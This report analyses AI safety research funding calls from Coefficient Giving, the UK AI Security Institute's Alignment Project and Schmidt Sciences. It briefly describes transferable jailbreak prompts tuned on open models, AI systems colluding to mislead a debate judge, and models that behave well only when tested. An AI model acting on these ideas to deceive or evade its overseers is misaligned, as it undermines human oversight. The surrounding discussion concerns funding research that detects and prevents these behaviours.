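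Mendel's main lesson was that grantmakers do their most valuable work before a proposal arrives. Mendel spent most of the job trying to get better proposals by writing calls, suggesting topics to researchers and encouraging applicants to be more ambitious. The team had roughly tripled both its staff and its grants in a year, and Mendel thought the grants were doing about as much good per dollar as before. That is encouraging if true, since one would expect a funder to pick the best projects first, but many of the grants were too recent to judge.

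Open Philanthropy has examined a call more thoroughly before. It helped fund a competition run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, and then published a review, which Coefficient Giving still hosts. Staff considered whether the competition had helped the field grow, how good the projects were and what they had learned. A similar review of the 2025 call would be more useful than another estimate of the team's total spending.

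### What Coefficient Giving has run since

Coefficient Giving said in the 2025 job advertisement that it wanted to reopen the technical call from time to time, and perhaps keep it open permanently, if it could hire enough people. There is no sign that it had reopened the call by late 2026, although MATS was still offering its fellows the chance to help write future calls. A researcher who missed the 2025 deadline could therefore have had to wait more than a year for another call.

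The funder also ran many other calls. It launched one for better tests of AI capabilities at about the same time as the technical call, and it took applications for work on AI governance until January 2026. Coefficient Giving then opened a biosecurity call with a May deadline. In June it offered $10 million to $30 million for research and policy work on how advanced AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026).

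Coefficient Giving called for projects that use AI to improve forecasting and reasoning, and stopped taking applications on 7 February 2026. Less than three weeks later, when applicants had already done their work, it changed strategy and announced that it was closing the fund behind the call. According to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, it would still review the proposals but expected to fund fewer than it had planned.

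The technical programme is limited by a shortage of grantmakers rather than money. Coefficient Giving expected to allocate around $1 billion in 2026 across AI safety and catastrophic biological risks, and was trying to hire more than ten people to help do so. A staff member argued in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, but had very few advisers to find and check projects for them. The AI governance team has also turned to recruiters to find founders for new organisations, according to *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*. This may start a particular organisation faster than waiting for the right person to answer a call, but the recruiters still need to know where to find suitable people.

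### Does a funder's list narrow the field?

A professor new to alignment who sees a funder's eight favourite topics will probably propose one of them. If hundreds of newcomers do the same, the field grows without becoming much more varied, and any mistake in the funder's judgement spreads to the labs it supports. Coefficient Giving told job applicants that its grantmakers' work included "setting incentives for the entire field".

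Open Philanthropy's staff have provided some of the best evidence for this worry. They acknowledged in the call that the list favoured areas their evaluators already knew. Mendel's colleague wrote that the team would have made fewer and less effective grants in interpretability and theory without Mendel, who knew those subjects far better than the colleague did. Mendel added that when the team neglects a subject, it often lacks the time to think about it or the expertise to judge proposals. So which research gets funded depends partly on who happens to accept a job at the funder.

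Another commenter on Mendel's post thought the gap was serious. They believed most of the funder's grantmakers lack a strong technical understanding of the hardest parts of alignment, so they seldom support the work that people with that understanding think would help. The commenter had an agenda, having sent Coefficient Giving a list of about ten people to consider. Still, the marks on the 2025 list are consistent with the complaint. Open Philanthropy set a high bar for wholly new approaches to aligning superintelligence, although it admitted that every existing approach might fail.

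The case for a list is that newcomers need direction. NSF gave its applicants a broad definition of safety and received many projects about cars and robots. Open Philanthropy's guide explained why each problem mattered, which earlier papers to read and what would make a project irrelevant. Without it, a newcomer would have to learn these things from a busy expert. One reader of Mendel's post was using the call to help people who wanted to enter the field think of experiments, so the list was useful even to some people who never applied.

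Open Philanthropy also accepted ideas from outside the list and expected to fund some of them. It said that the 21 areas were not meant to be objectively the most important. However, it gave priority to proposals that fitted the list, so applicants with unusual ideas faced worse odds. A high bar for radical proposals is understandable, since they are hard to judge and many will be bad. But it means that the staff's limited expertise counts against an original proposal twice, first when they write the list and again when they review proposals outside it.

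The list probably helped most newcomers, because an inexperienced researcher is more likely to waste a grant on an irrelevant problem than to have a brilliant idea that the funder fails to recognise. But the exceptions matter, and Coefficient Giving could make room for them while keeping the list. The commenter who criticised its grantmakers suggested letting experienced researchers distribute some of the money, since many of them would rather not leave research to work for a funder. Coefficient Giving could also publish how many proposals from outside the 21 areas it received and how many it funded. If it funded almost none, its openness to other ideas made little difference.

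## The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. It organised its call by academic discipline, so that an economist could go straight to the questions for economists, whereas Open Philanthropy had organised its 2025 call, which closed three months earlier, around problems that alignment researchers already studied. The programme received more than 800 applications and funded 60 projects. The institute promised a second round for summer 2026, but by August it thought one unlikely that year.

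### The coalition

The institute started the project with nine partners and over £15 million. By February 2026, six more partners had joined and total funding had passed £27 million.

| | At launch, July 2025 | Added by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public bodies | UK AI Security Institute, Canadian AI Safety Institute, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | Australia's AI Safety Institute |
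| Companies | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Philanthropies, investors and research organisations | CIFAR, Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy |
| Total funding | Over £15 million | Over £27 million |

Only a few of the contributions are public. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the £12 million added after the launch. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, committed $1 million, presumably in Canadian dollars.

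CIFAR committed $1 million and funded four Canadian projects, each of which received $165,000 for one year and might get a second year of funding (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). The first year costs $660,000 in total, so the $1 million would not cover a full second year for all four. Two of the grants went to Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, according to Amii (2026), the Alberta institute where both are fellows. Both already held Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, so they were not new to CIFAR.

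The UK AI Security Institute let each partner in the Alignment Project score applications by its own criteria. This probably made it easier to recruit governments, which often want to spend research money in their own countries. It also meant that an applicant's chances could depend on where they worked and which partner liked their topic. The guidance for applicants did not explain the partners' criteria.

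OpenAI's contribution raised a more obvious worry, because the company builds the kind of systems that the grantees would study. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, its money did not influence the selection process and only let the programme fund more of the projects it had already vetted. The timing supports this, since the institute was looking for more money in November 2025, after it had reviewed the applications, and OpenAI announced its grant the following February. OpenAI did have an earlier connection to the programme through its board member Zico Kolter, who had been on the advisory board since the launch, but there is no sign that he took part in choosing grants.

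OpenAI's reason for giving the money was that AI companies have an advantage mainly in research that needs their newest models and a lot of computing power. If the methods that companies now use stop working on more capable systems, somebody will need to have tried other ideas. Outside researchers can try these ideas without fitting their work to a company's plans.

### Choosing 60 projects from 800

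In the 500-word problem statement, applicants explained what problem they wanted to solve, why it mattered, how they would solve it and what was new about their approach. They also listed up to five earlier pieces of research. One person could submit several EOIs for different projects, and the institute did not limit the number from each university.

The institute judged the EOIs on five criteria. Relevance required applicants to show that they understood the problem and would add something to the institute's research priorities. Feasibility required a clear method and a realistic plan. Innovation required more than a slight improvement on existing work. Actionability required a definite output and a plan to get it to the people who could use it. Capacity covered the team's expertise and track record, and whether its budget made sense.

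An application had to pass all five, so a brilliant idea could not make up for an inexperienced team. This is a demanding rule. Suppose a proposal has an 80% chance of passing each criterion and the five judgements are independent. Its chance of passing them all is then

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

or about one in three. The rule should keep out projects with a serious flaw, but it is hard on a mathematician who has an original idea, no experience of alignment and no obvious user for the result. Reviewers may have been more flexible in practice. The UK AI Security Institute also told applicants that it would evaluate EOIs "holistically".

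The institute's Research Sponsors reviewed the expressions of interest and then helped the shortlisted applicants. A sponsor could suggest a narrower question or a better method, point out risks and check that the budget matched the research. A separate panel with no sponsors on it then made recommendations, and a Selection Board made the funding decisions.

The institute shortlisted 101 of just over 800 applications, or about 13%. It funded 60 of the 101, or 59%, for an overall success rate of about 7.5%. This limited applicants' wasted effort, since most of those who failed had written no more than about 1,200 words, and those who spent several weeks on a full proposal had a better-than-even chance of funding. The US National Science Foundation, by contrast, had asked all applicants for a full proposal at the start.

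The independent panel saw only one application in eight because the institute's own researchers had already rejected the rest based on a short form. This was a drawback because expert reviewers often disagree even about full proposals. An outsider who explained a good idea badly would have been most likely to fail at this first stage, before anyone could help.

### A one-week review

Applications closed just before midnight on Wednesday 10 September 2025, and the institute planned to announce the first results on 17 September. To judge 800 expressions of interest in those five working days, staff would have had to review 160 a day. They could have started on early applications before the deadline, but researchers tend to apply at the last minute.

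The institute does not appear to have published when applicants heard the first results, so it is unclear whether they came on schedule. The later stages took longer than planned. Shortlisted applicants had until 15 October to finish their full proposals, and the institute aimed to tell them its decisions between 5 and 19 November. On 27 November, Geoffrey Irving (2025), then the institute's chief scientist, was still looking for money. He wrote on the social network Bluesky that the alignment team had reviewed all the applications and found about 100 "very promising", which left a funding gap of £13 million to £17 million. The institute announced the 60 awards on 20 February 2026, three months after the last planned date for decisions, though it may have told some winners privately before then.

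A lack of money probably caused more of this delay than slow reviewing did. By late November the institute knew which proposals it liked but could not afford them all. It then raised £12 million in under three months, so the wait seems to have allowed it to fund many more projects. An established professor could put up with the uncertainty, but it could have been expensive for someone who had planned to leave a job and start a group in December.

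### What the terms meant for a new group

Several of the institute's rules were difficult for groups with little money or few staff. The institute paid monthly in arrears, so a team awarded £300,000 over 18 months had to spend nearly £17,000 each month before it could claim the money back. A nonprofit with two staff and £30,000 in the bank might be unable to pay salaries if one reimbursement came late.

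Projects that the institute paid for directly were also shorter, at 4 to 6 months instead of the usual 6 to 24, although it would accept longer ones. Four months is less time than many universities need to hire a postdoc. The guidance gives no reason for the shorter period, but annual government budgets may explain it. A four-month project that began in December would end close to the start of the next financial year.

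Someone at the institute's August webinar complained about the same problem. Projects were supposed to begin about two weeks after the group signed its funding agreement, which left no time to recruit. The institute replied that applicants could include recruitment in their timetables and that it would not reject a strong proposal on these grounds alone. New faculty members who were still hiring could ask for a later start, such as March 2026. This was one of the most useful concessions for new research leaders, since many would have had a laboratory but no staff.

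Lead applicants needed an employment contract, so whether PhD students could lead a project depended on the country where they studied. Universities in the Netherlands and much of Scandinavia usually employ their PhD students, who could therefore apply, whereas most British and American students would have needed a member of staff to lead the project. The rule makes sense for a programme that wants to fund established principal investigators, but it stopped some young researchers from leading projects only because of how their universities pay them.

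A PI who changed university would lose the grant, whereas American federal agencies often let professors take grants with them. Early-career researchers are more likely to move than senior ones, and a good alignment grant may help them get a better job, so the rule could penalise people whose careers the grant had helped.

The institute would not pay for training because it expected teams to have the necessary skills already, which is odd for a call that also invited people who had never considered alignment before. The sponsors partly made up for this by offering support during the project. A statistician new to the subject could discuss the work with an alignment researcher every month for free, which may be more useful than a course. In autumn 2025 the institute also held a conference in London where newcomers and experienced alignment researchers could discuss new approaches in detail.

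Independent researchers could apply alone or in pairs, and the institute said it would usually match them with an organisation to receive and manage the grant. People leaving jobs in industry could therefore apply without first setting up a nonprofit.

Through the programme, private investors in the coalition could also buy stakes in companies working on alignment. They might pay for growth that a short grant would not cover, but they would expect the company to make money, and the institute warned that they might want some control over what the company published. For grants, the institute decided any restrictions on publication case by case. University researchers would want to settle this before signing, since junior staff need publications to get their next job.

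### Why the institute looked beyond AI safety

The Alignment Project's staff wrote on the Alignment Forum that they had deliberately chosen areas they thought the AI safety community "underrates". They sorted their questions by discipline, from most theoretical to most experimental, and suggested that readers skip to their own subject. The disciplines included complexity theory, economics, game theory, cognitive science, information theory and cryptography.

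In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving later explained that this variety is needed because safety teams at AI companies tend to choose from a fairly narrow set of strategies, partly because of groupthink, and the world will need others if those fail. Irving had left the AI company DeepMind for the institute in 2023 believing that most useful safety research belonged inside AI companies, because they had the best models and the most computing power. Irving now called that view "a bad take", while accepting that companies are the best place for some research.

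Complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require, is an example of an outside field that might help, because checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. Suppose a computer has multiplied two very large tables of numbers. To check the result without repeating the calculation, a person can multiply a random list of zeros and ones by the two original tables in turn, multiply the same list by the claimed result, and see whether the outcomes match. Each check has at least a 50% chance of revealing a mistake, so a wrong result has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 checks with fresh random lists.

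Complexity theorists have found ways to check much harder calculations by questioning a powerful system they don't need to trust. Shafi Goldwasser, who helped invent these methods, is on the Alignment Project's advisory board. Researchers hope that people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves in a similar way. Irving and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed one such method, called debate, in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which has the better case. A false argument should contain a flaw, and the opposing system has a reason to find it.

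One difficulty is that whether advice is good is a much vaguer question than whether a multiplication is correct. Two systems might also agree to mislead the judge, or one might win with an argument that exploits a common human mistake. Cognitive scientists could help, since they study when people's judgements go wrong. Economists have spent decades on the related problem of how to get good work from someone who knows more than you do and may want something different.

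Some of the advisers hoped for mathematical guarantees. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University, argued on the project's website that an alignment method has to work even when a powerful process is, in effect, searching for its weaknesses. Tests can miss a weakness that such a search would find, while a proof rules out every weakness of a certain type. But a proof depends on its assumptions, and a result proved for a simplified model of an AI system may not hold for a real one.

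UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* described some areas in more detail than others, mainly because the staff or their collaborators had already worked on them. On the Alignment Forum, the staff gave the example of scalable oversight and debate, an area Irving had helped to create. A newcomer who wanted clear instructions would therefore have found the most there. The staff said they would consider projects outside the listed areas and pointed applicants to the research agendas of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research for ideas.

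A second part of the call covered AI control, which was also on Open Philanthropy's list in the form of control evaluations. This part was closer to what AI safety organisations already did. When the institute began studying control, no developer had safeguards against sabotage by its own models. By the time Irving left, OpenAI and Anthropic were both using monitors to guard against it.

### Three of the projects

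The institute described three projects to illustrate the range of its awards. They give a good sense of what it meant by alignment research, but they are unlikely to be typical of the 60 because the institute picked them itself.

The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris study how rules and information affect people's behaviour. For example, an employer who cannot watch a worker all day may offer a bonus for good results, and an auctioneer may choose rules that lead bidders to reveal what they would really pay. Bergemann and Morris plan to treat the control of AI systems as the same type of problem. One part of their project examines how an AI system's behaviour adapts to a user's preferences over time, and the trade-offs this creates.

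The other part is about memory. A developer can decide what an AI system remembers, which a manager cannot do with an employee. This could create new ways to supervise the system, such as asking it the same question twice, with no memory of the first answer, and checking whether the answers agree. Economists have good tools for analysing such choices, but the problem does not arise with human workers, so the project looks like a real change of subject as well as a new use for familiar theory. It is probably the best of the three examples of what the institute hoped an open call would find.

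At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli work on optimisers, the procedures that adjust an AI model during training to reduce its errors. Training is often compared to a ball rolling downhill until it rests in a valley, with each valley a different version of the finished model. Current optimisers usually find a good valley, but it is hard to predict which one. Silverstein and the physicist G. Bruno De Luca developed a method in which the ball keeps moving, as if there were no friction, and researchers can predict how likely it is to be in any given region. The project will test whether the method works on larger models and can steer training towards a model that behaves as intended.

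This project is further from alignment. Steering training towards an aligned model requires knowing what distinguishes it from a misaligned one that gives the same answers in tests, and a more predictable optimiser does not provide that knowledge. The method also existed before the grant, and one of the project's aims is to make training faster and improve the models' performance, which any AI developer would welcome. The research could still prove important, but a sceptic would see it as a physics project with alignment added as an application.

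LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, intends its Scientist AI to explain the world without pursuing goals of its own. The funded project has two parts. The first tracks where information on the web came from and how reliable it is, so the system can distinguish fact from opinion and is less likely to pick up people's bad habits. In the second, one component proposes explanations and another checks them. The two components communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little tendency to pursue goals as possible.

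The project addresses alignment more directly than the other two, but it did not bring a new leader into the field. The three examples show that the institute funded both new people and promising research by people already committed to the subject, and a count of 60 projects does not distinguish between them.

### Advisers with ties to a grantee

Bengio was on the Alignment Project's advisory board from its launch. LawZero lists Bengio as its co-president, scientific director and a board member. The advisers' stated job was to guide the programme's direction and research focus, which is different from choosing projects. Nothing published by the institute suggests that Bengio had a say in LawZero's application. Still, an adviser who helps decide what kind of research a fund should support can help their own organisation without seeing its proposal.

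LawZero was also connected to the institute's staff. LawZero's *Team* page lists Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, alongside professors and the heads of other research organisations, and its *Geoffrey Irving* page has a short biography. Neither page gives his role at LawZero or the date the connection began, so it may have begun after the awards. If it began before them, it would matter more than Bengio's seat on the advisory board, because Irving reviewed applications.

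The institute addressed conflicts of interest in one sentence of its answers to applicants, writing of the first review that they "will be considered from this stage onwards". It did not define a conflict or say whether reviewers with one had to leave the room, and the announcement of the awards did not mention any conflicts. That announcement named Bengio as LawZero's founder but not as an adviser to the project. The government's press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, named him as an adviser but did not mention LawZero.

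LawZero's connections do not prove that it was funded because of them. Bengio is among the most cited scientists in the world, and Schmidt Sciences had already chosen to fund work on a Scientist AI. In a field this small, a fund that avoided everyone with ties to a possible applicant would have few knowledgeable advisers. But the institute could have disclosed such ties, as Open Philanthropy did in its 2023 benchmark call. It could have named the people on its panel and board and said who had stepped aside from which decisions.

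### Was the £27 million awarded?

Official accounts differ on whether £27 million was the amount available or the amount awarded. In February 2026, the British government said that £27 million "will now be made available" through the fund, and the UK AI Security Institute described it as the total funding available for alignment research. By August, the institute said on the project's home page that over £27 million "were awarded" to over 60 projects in the first round.

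Both statements could be true. In February the government was planning a second round, so some of the £27 million may have been meant for it. The institute might then have spent the remainder on a few more first-round projects, which would explain why "60" became "over 60". Alternatively, whoever updated the home page may have treated the size of the fund as the amount it had given out.

Irving's November appeal implies an average of roughly £280,000 to £320,000 per project, if £15 million plus another £13 million to £17 million would have paid for about 100 projects. At that average, 60 projects would cost between £17 million and £19 million. Spending £27 million on 60 projects would require a much higher average of £450,000. That is possible, since grants went up to £1 million and the winners may have had larger budgets than the others. The £27 million may also include cloud credits and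 private investment.

"Made available" is therefore the safer description. A list of the grants and their amounts would settle the matter and show how much of the money went to newcomers.

### The missing second round

The government said in a February press release that a second round would open in the summer, and the institute repeated this on its website. In the later notice on the home page, the institute said it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026" but expected to offer further academic grants. The notice gave no reason.

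There are a few plausible explanations. If the first round really did use all £27 million, the institute would have needed to raise a new fund. Reviewing another 800 applications would have taken its researchers a lot of time, and they already had 60 projects to advise. Irving was also leaving, for family reasons, to start a nonprofit in California, while continuing to advise the institute. Irving did not mention the grants when explaining the move, so there is no good evidence that the departure affected them.

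Irving's new organisation, Resolution, has a similar purpose to part of the Alignment Project. *Resolution (fka Sequent)* argues that AI companies rely on experiments and leave promising theoretical ideas unexplored, and that no large organisation is devoted to alignment theory. The institute had tried to fill this gap by giving small grants to theorists in many universities. A single organisation can pay people for longer and let them work together every day, but it will probably employ fewer economists and physicists who also train students in their own departments.

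The institute has two smaller grant schemes, neither of which is a good replacement for the Alignment Project. Its Systemic Safety Grants gave 20 projects up to £200,000 each to protect services such as hospitals, banks and transport from problems caused by AI, according to the institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*. Its Challenge Fund opened in March 2025. The institute's *Grants* page describes awards of £50,000 to £200,000 for research on AI security, including cyber-attacks and the misuse of AI. The fund's upper limit is a fifth of the Alignment Project's, which makes it hard to build a research group on one award.

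The Challenge Fund asked for research that would not happen without its money, and more funders should do the same. The Alignment Project asked applicants to explain why they needed funding, but this was part of a 200-word note on the budget and not one of the five criteria. Applicants have an incentive to say they need the money, so a funder would have to check their answers.

Without another round, the 41 shortlisted teams that the institute had turned down had no obvious place to send a revised proposal, although it had told unsuccessful applicants that they could reapply in future rounds. This was also a problem for the winners, because a group that began a one-year project in March 2026 would need new money by March 2027 and could ask the institute for more, but had no guarantee of getting it.

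## Schmidt Sciences' grants for AI safety science

Schmidt Sciences, one of the Alignment Project's partners, also runs its own grant competitions. In 2025, its second year, it chose 47 fairly small AI safety projects in two rounds. In 2026 it invited proposals for $5 million or more and told applicants it was most interested in the large, ambitious ones.

| | First round | Inference-time compute | Science of Trustworthy AI |
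|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Awards in February 2025 | Closed April 2025 | Closed May 2026 |
| Subject | Testing language models | Safety of reasoning models | Misalignment, measurement and oversight |
| Grant size | Average about $370,000 | Up to $500,000 | Up to $1M, or $1M–$5M and above |
| Length | Unpublished | 12–18 months | 1–3 years |
| Projects funded | 27 | 20 | No list by mid-November 2026 |

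### The first round

The programme first focused on safety testing. Schmidt Sciences' draft research agenda, *SAFE-AI* (2024), said that safety benchmarks rarely had a clear scientific basis and soon became useless as models improved. It asked for general test-building methods that researchers could keep using as models changed.

One of the research problems the program covered was contamination. Developers train language models on much of the web, which may include the questions and answers of a published test, so a model can do well from memory. Researchers can check for this by rewording the questions. If a model gets 90% of the originals right but only 60% of equally hard new versions, memory probably explains much of the first score. But a model may also have learned something general from similar questions, which is a legitimate reason to score well. At least two of the 27 projects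 were about contamination, including one on what should count as contamination.

The agenda also included the question of whether results from small or openly available models hold for the largest ones. This matters a great deal to universities, which can rarely examine the largest models from the inside. If the results don't carry over, developers will learn little about their best systems from much of the work a university lab can afford to do.

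The draft excluded several subjects that other alignment funders wanted: catastrophic risks, new methods for making models safer, and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures), which it described as engineering rather than basic science. As a result, much of the first round was safety research in a broad sense, and only some of it was about alignment.

Schmidt Sciences didn't explain in its announcement how it had found or chosen the 27 projects, or say how many applicants there were. Researchers presumably did submit proposals, since the draft agenda included advice for "proposers" and Schmidt Sciences promised "additional calls for proposals" in the announcement. But it is unclear whether anyone could apply or only people the staff had approached. Adams (2025), in *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*, quoted a description of a team that "seeks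 out researchers pursuing early-stage, high-risk hypotheses", which sounds more like scouting than an open competition.

The average award was modest and would leave about $333,000 for research if overhead took the full 10% the funder allowed. If a postdoc costs a lab $100,000 a year, that would pay for one postdoc for a little over three years, or three for about one year. Grantees also got computing from the Center for AI Safety and API access to OpenAI's models, so they could spend more of the grant on staff. Schmidt Sciences planned to bring grantees together in California later in 2025 to meet each other and organisations interested in AI safety.

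### Three of the 27 projects

Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out to measure how well AI agents can carry out complex cyberattacks. Researchers usually test this by giving an agent a computer system with a known flaw and checking whether it can break in. With a good benchmark, developers would have a warning before their agents became useful to criminals. The draft agenda had excluded research on cybersecurity capabilities, so the funder had either changed its mind or never meant to apply the exclusion strictly.

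Bo Li, also at Illinois, planned a virtual environment in which software automatically attacks AI systems and records how they fail. Adams reported that Li wanted to find out how much access to a model different kinds of evaluation require. Outside testers can often only send a model questions and read its answers, while the model's developer can also inspect its internal activity. If testing with questions alone misses serious failures, governments would have a reason to demand more access for independent testers.

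The third project was on adversarial transfer, in which an attack designed for one model also works on others. An attacker can download an open model, adjust a prompt thousands of times until the model stops refusing a harmful request, then try the same prompt on a commercial model whose workings are secret. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program*, Zico Kolter would look for the causes. Different companies' models might share a weakness because of similar training data, for example, or similar safety training, and the remedy would depend on the cause.

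These are sensible uses of a few hundred thousand dollars, but they don't look like career changes. Kolter had published ways to bypass the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Google Bard in 2023, and Kang was already known for exposing weaknesses in AI systems. Twelve of the 27 project titles mention agents, which is better evidence that the round drew people towards newer problems. Even so, a computer scientist could reach many of those topics from ordinary work on software or security.

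### The round on reasoning models

The next competition, an open call on inference-time compute, opened on 13 March 2025. Inference-time compute is the computing a model uses to answer a question after its training is finished. AI companies had recently found that models did much better on hard problems if they could write out a long chain of reasoning first. This gave researchers a new way to check a model, by reading its reasoning, but they didn't know how far they could trust it.

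Schmidt Sciences' *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025) asked applicants to name the most critical safety problem or opportunity created by models that use inference-time compute, and to explain how they would address it. Applicants had 500 words and a deadline of 30 April. Open Philanthropy's call, which closed the same month, gave researchers 21 areas to choose from. A single broad question leaves more room for unexpected ideas, but it is harder for newcomers, who have to know the field well enough to say which problem matters most.

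Schmidt Sciences then invited some applicants to write full proposals, which it would judge on novelty, likely importance, fit with the programme and the applicant's track record. It wanted teams that could begin in the third quarter of 2025 and finish within 18 months, and asked what staff and equipment each team already had. A new lab might spend the first six months hiring, whereas an established one could move a student onto the project.

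Schmidt Sciences lists 20 projects from this round. One is about Hawthorne effects, the idea that workers behave differently when they know someone is studying them. A model that recognises a safety test might likewise behave well only during the test. Another is about motivated reasoning, in which people decide what they want to believe and then find arguments for it. Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026) reports that Aylin Caliskan received $300,000 for work on that subject, well below the limit. If all 20 projects had received the maximum, the round would have cost $10 million, about the same as the first.

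### The 2026 call

By 2026 the programme had been renamed the Science of Trustworthy AI, and its agenda was much closer to alignment. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) set three aims for the programme.

The first is to explain and predict misalignment. Suppose a company rewards a model whenever users rate its answers as helpful. The model may learn to seek approval instead of being helpful. This would be hard to notice in training, because people usually approve of helpful answers, but it would show when the right answer is unwelcome. The agenda called for research on why models learn such substitute goals, whether researchers can detect them inside a model before its release, and how the danger changes as models become more capable.

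The second aim combines measurement with ways to change models. The agenda called for safety tests with construct validity, as did Open Philanthropy's 2023 benchmark call. The tests were also meant to predict how a model behaves in real use and to stay informative after developers start training models to pass them, which is where many tests fail. The agenda also called for interventions that change what a model has learned, because a model trained only to give better answers may return to its old behaviour in an unfamiliar situation. The 2024 draft had excluded new safety methods of this kind from funding.

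The last aim covers scalable oversight and the risks that arise when many AI systems interact. Most earlier work on scalable oversight was theoretical. Schmidt Sciences wanted experiments to show when the proposed methods work and when they fail, and considered grouping projects to speed up this work.

The call had two tiers. Tier 1 offered up to $1 million and Tier 2 offered $1 million to $5 million or more, both for one to three years. Proposals were due on 17 May 2026, and Schmidt Sciences promised decisions in the summer. It used the same criteria for both tiers but set a higher bar for Tier 2, and staff and outside reviewers judged the proposals together. Applicants could request money for computing or time on the funder's own processors. They could also get help from professional software engineers, whom few small labs can afford to employ.

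Schmidt Sciences does not appear to have announced the winners, how many projects it funded or how it divided the money between the tiers. In September 2026 its programme page still showed only the 47 earlier projects. In mid-November the news on its home page included new fellowships, $10 million for research on AI and the humanities and $26 million for climate research, but no awards from this call. The decisions may have been delayed, or staff may have told the winners privately. Universities can also be slow to announce awards. Tech Policy Lab reported Caliskan's 2025 award only in April 2026.

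### Why fund academics with large, long grants?

Schmidt Sciences thinks academics are underused, and it also argues that the field has too many isolated findings. For example, a lab shows that one model misbehaves in one situation, or that a fix works for one model, but nobody knows whether the result holds in other models or situations.

Testing whether a fix works across models and settings is expensive. Testing it on one model in one setting takes one experiment, but testing it on five families of models, at four sizes each and in ten settings, takes 200. The work may also require a statistician to design the measurements, engineers to run them and time to repeat the ones that fail. One well-run team with $3 million might settle a question, whereas ten labs with $300,000 each could easily produce ten more isolated findings.

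This is a good argument for some large grants, though money does only so much to narrow the gap with the companies. Even $5 million buys little computing by the standards of a leading AI developer, and credits for a commercial model let researchers prompt it but not see how it works. Large academic grants make the most sense for theory or for problems that researchers can study on open models.

The two parts of the argument are also in tension. If many capable academics have never worked on AI safety, a funder could reach more of them with many small grants than with a few large ones. Large grants will tend to go to the least underused professors, who have already shown that they can run a big safety project.

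### What larger grants do to a newcomer's chances

$10 million pays for 27 projects at the first round's average, but only ten at $1 million each or three at $3 million each. Schmidt Sciences hasn't published the 2026 budget, which may be large enough to fund as many projects as before. If it isn't, a preference for big projects means fewer grants, and newcomers are likely to lose the most, because a reviewer can more easily risk $300,000 than $3 million on an unproven professor.

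Some of the call's other rules would also have made it harder for newcomers to apply. The funder favoured proposals from several labs working together, and someone new to the field knows fewer possible partners. The call mentioned no short first stage like the one in 2025, so a newcomer with an uncertain idea would have had to write a whole proposal to find out whether the funder was interested. The funder also advertised both open rounds on sites read by people already interested in alignment, posting *Schmidt Sciences Technical AI Safety RFP on Inference Time* on the Alignment Forum and *Schmidt Sciences’ request for proposals on the Science of Trustworthy AI* on LessWrong.

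A newcomer could join an experienced team's proposal. An economist who spends three years on such a team would learn more about alignment than one working alone for 18 months, and might then win a grant as the leader. Schmidt Sciences also gave priority in Tier 2 to projects that were a main focus for their leaders. A young professor whose career depends on the subject can show this more convincingly than a famous one with six other grants. The 2026 criteria included the team's expertise and time but, unlike the 2025 call, did not list track record separately.

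Three years of funding is also much better for a new lab than 18 months, because a PhD student can do most of a thesis in three years. The benefit is smaller if Schmidt Sciences pays the money in one-year gifts, as it usually does.

Newcomers could, however, apply for smaller grants. Tier 1 had no minimum, so a lab could still ask for $300,000. *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* describes the funder's pilot programme on detecting deception in AI models, with grants of $300,000 to $1 million. The joint call on groups of AI agents had a lower tier of up to $300,000 for exploratory research and pilot studies. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, junior faculty could compete if they showed they could deliver the project, and independent researchers could apply if they found a nonprofit to manage the money.

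A newcomer's prospects therefore depend on how much money stays in these smaller grants. A funder that gives many small awards and then offers the best recipients a large one can support many groups and still fund the strongest in depth. If large grants absorb most of the budget, newcomers will lose the small grants that could have led to a large one. Publishing how the budget is split between small and large grants, and how many lead investigators had no earlier safety grant, would show which is happening.

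### The AI2050 fellowships

Schmidt Sciences also funds AI safety research through AI2050, a separate programme for named individuals. Its name comes from an exercise in which researchers imagine that AI has turned out well by 2050 and ask which problems people had to solve first. FAR.AI's *Adam Gleave Named Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Early Career Fellow* (2025) reported that the Schmidts had committed $125 million to AI2050 over five years from 2022. That is about six times the likely maximum cost of the two 2025 safety rounds.

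Only part of this fellowship money goes to safety. Schmidt Sciences says fellows have also worked on drug discovery in Africa, maternal mortality, particle physics and household chores. It chooses senior fellows for their past contributions. The 28 fellows of 2025 shared more than $18 million, or roughly $640,000 each, well above the average grant in the first safety round. Of the 28 fellows named in 2026, 22 were early-career, according to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers.

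A new research leader who can get an early-career fellowship may therefore benefit more from it than from a small project grant. But these fellowships can also go to people already established in alignment. Adam Gleave was already running FAR.AI when he won one in 2025 to find and remove hidden behaviours in AI models.

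## Regranting, pooled funds and small grants that started organisations

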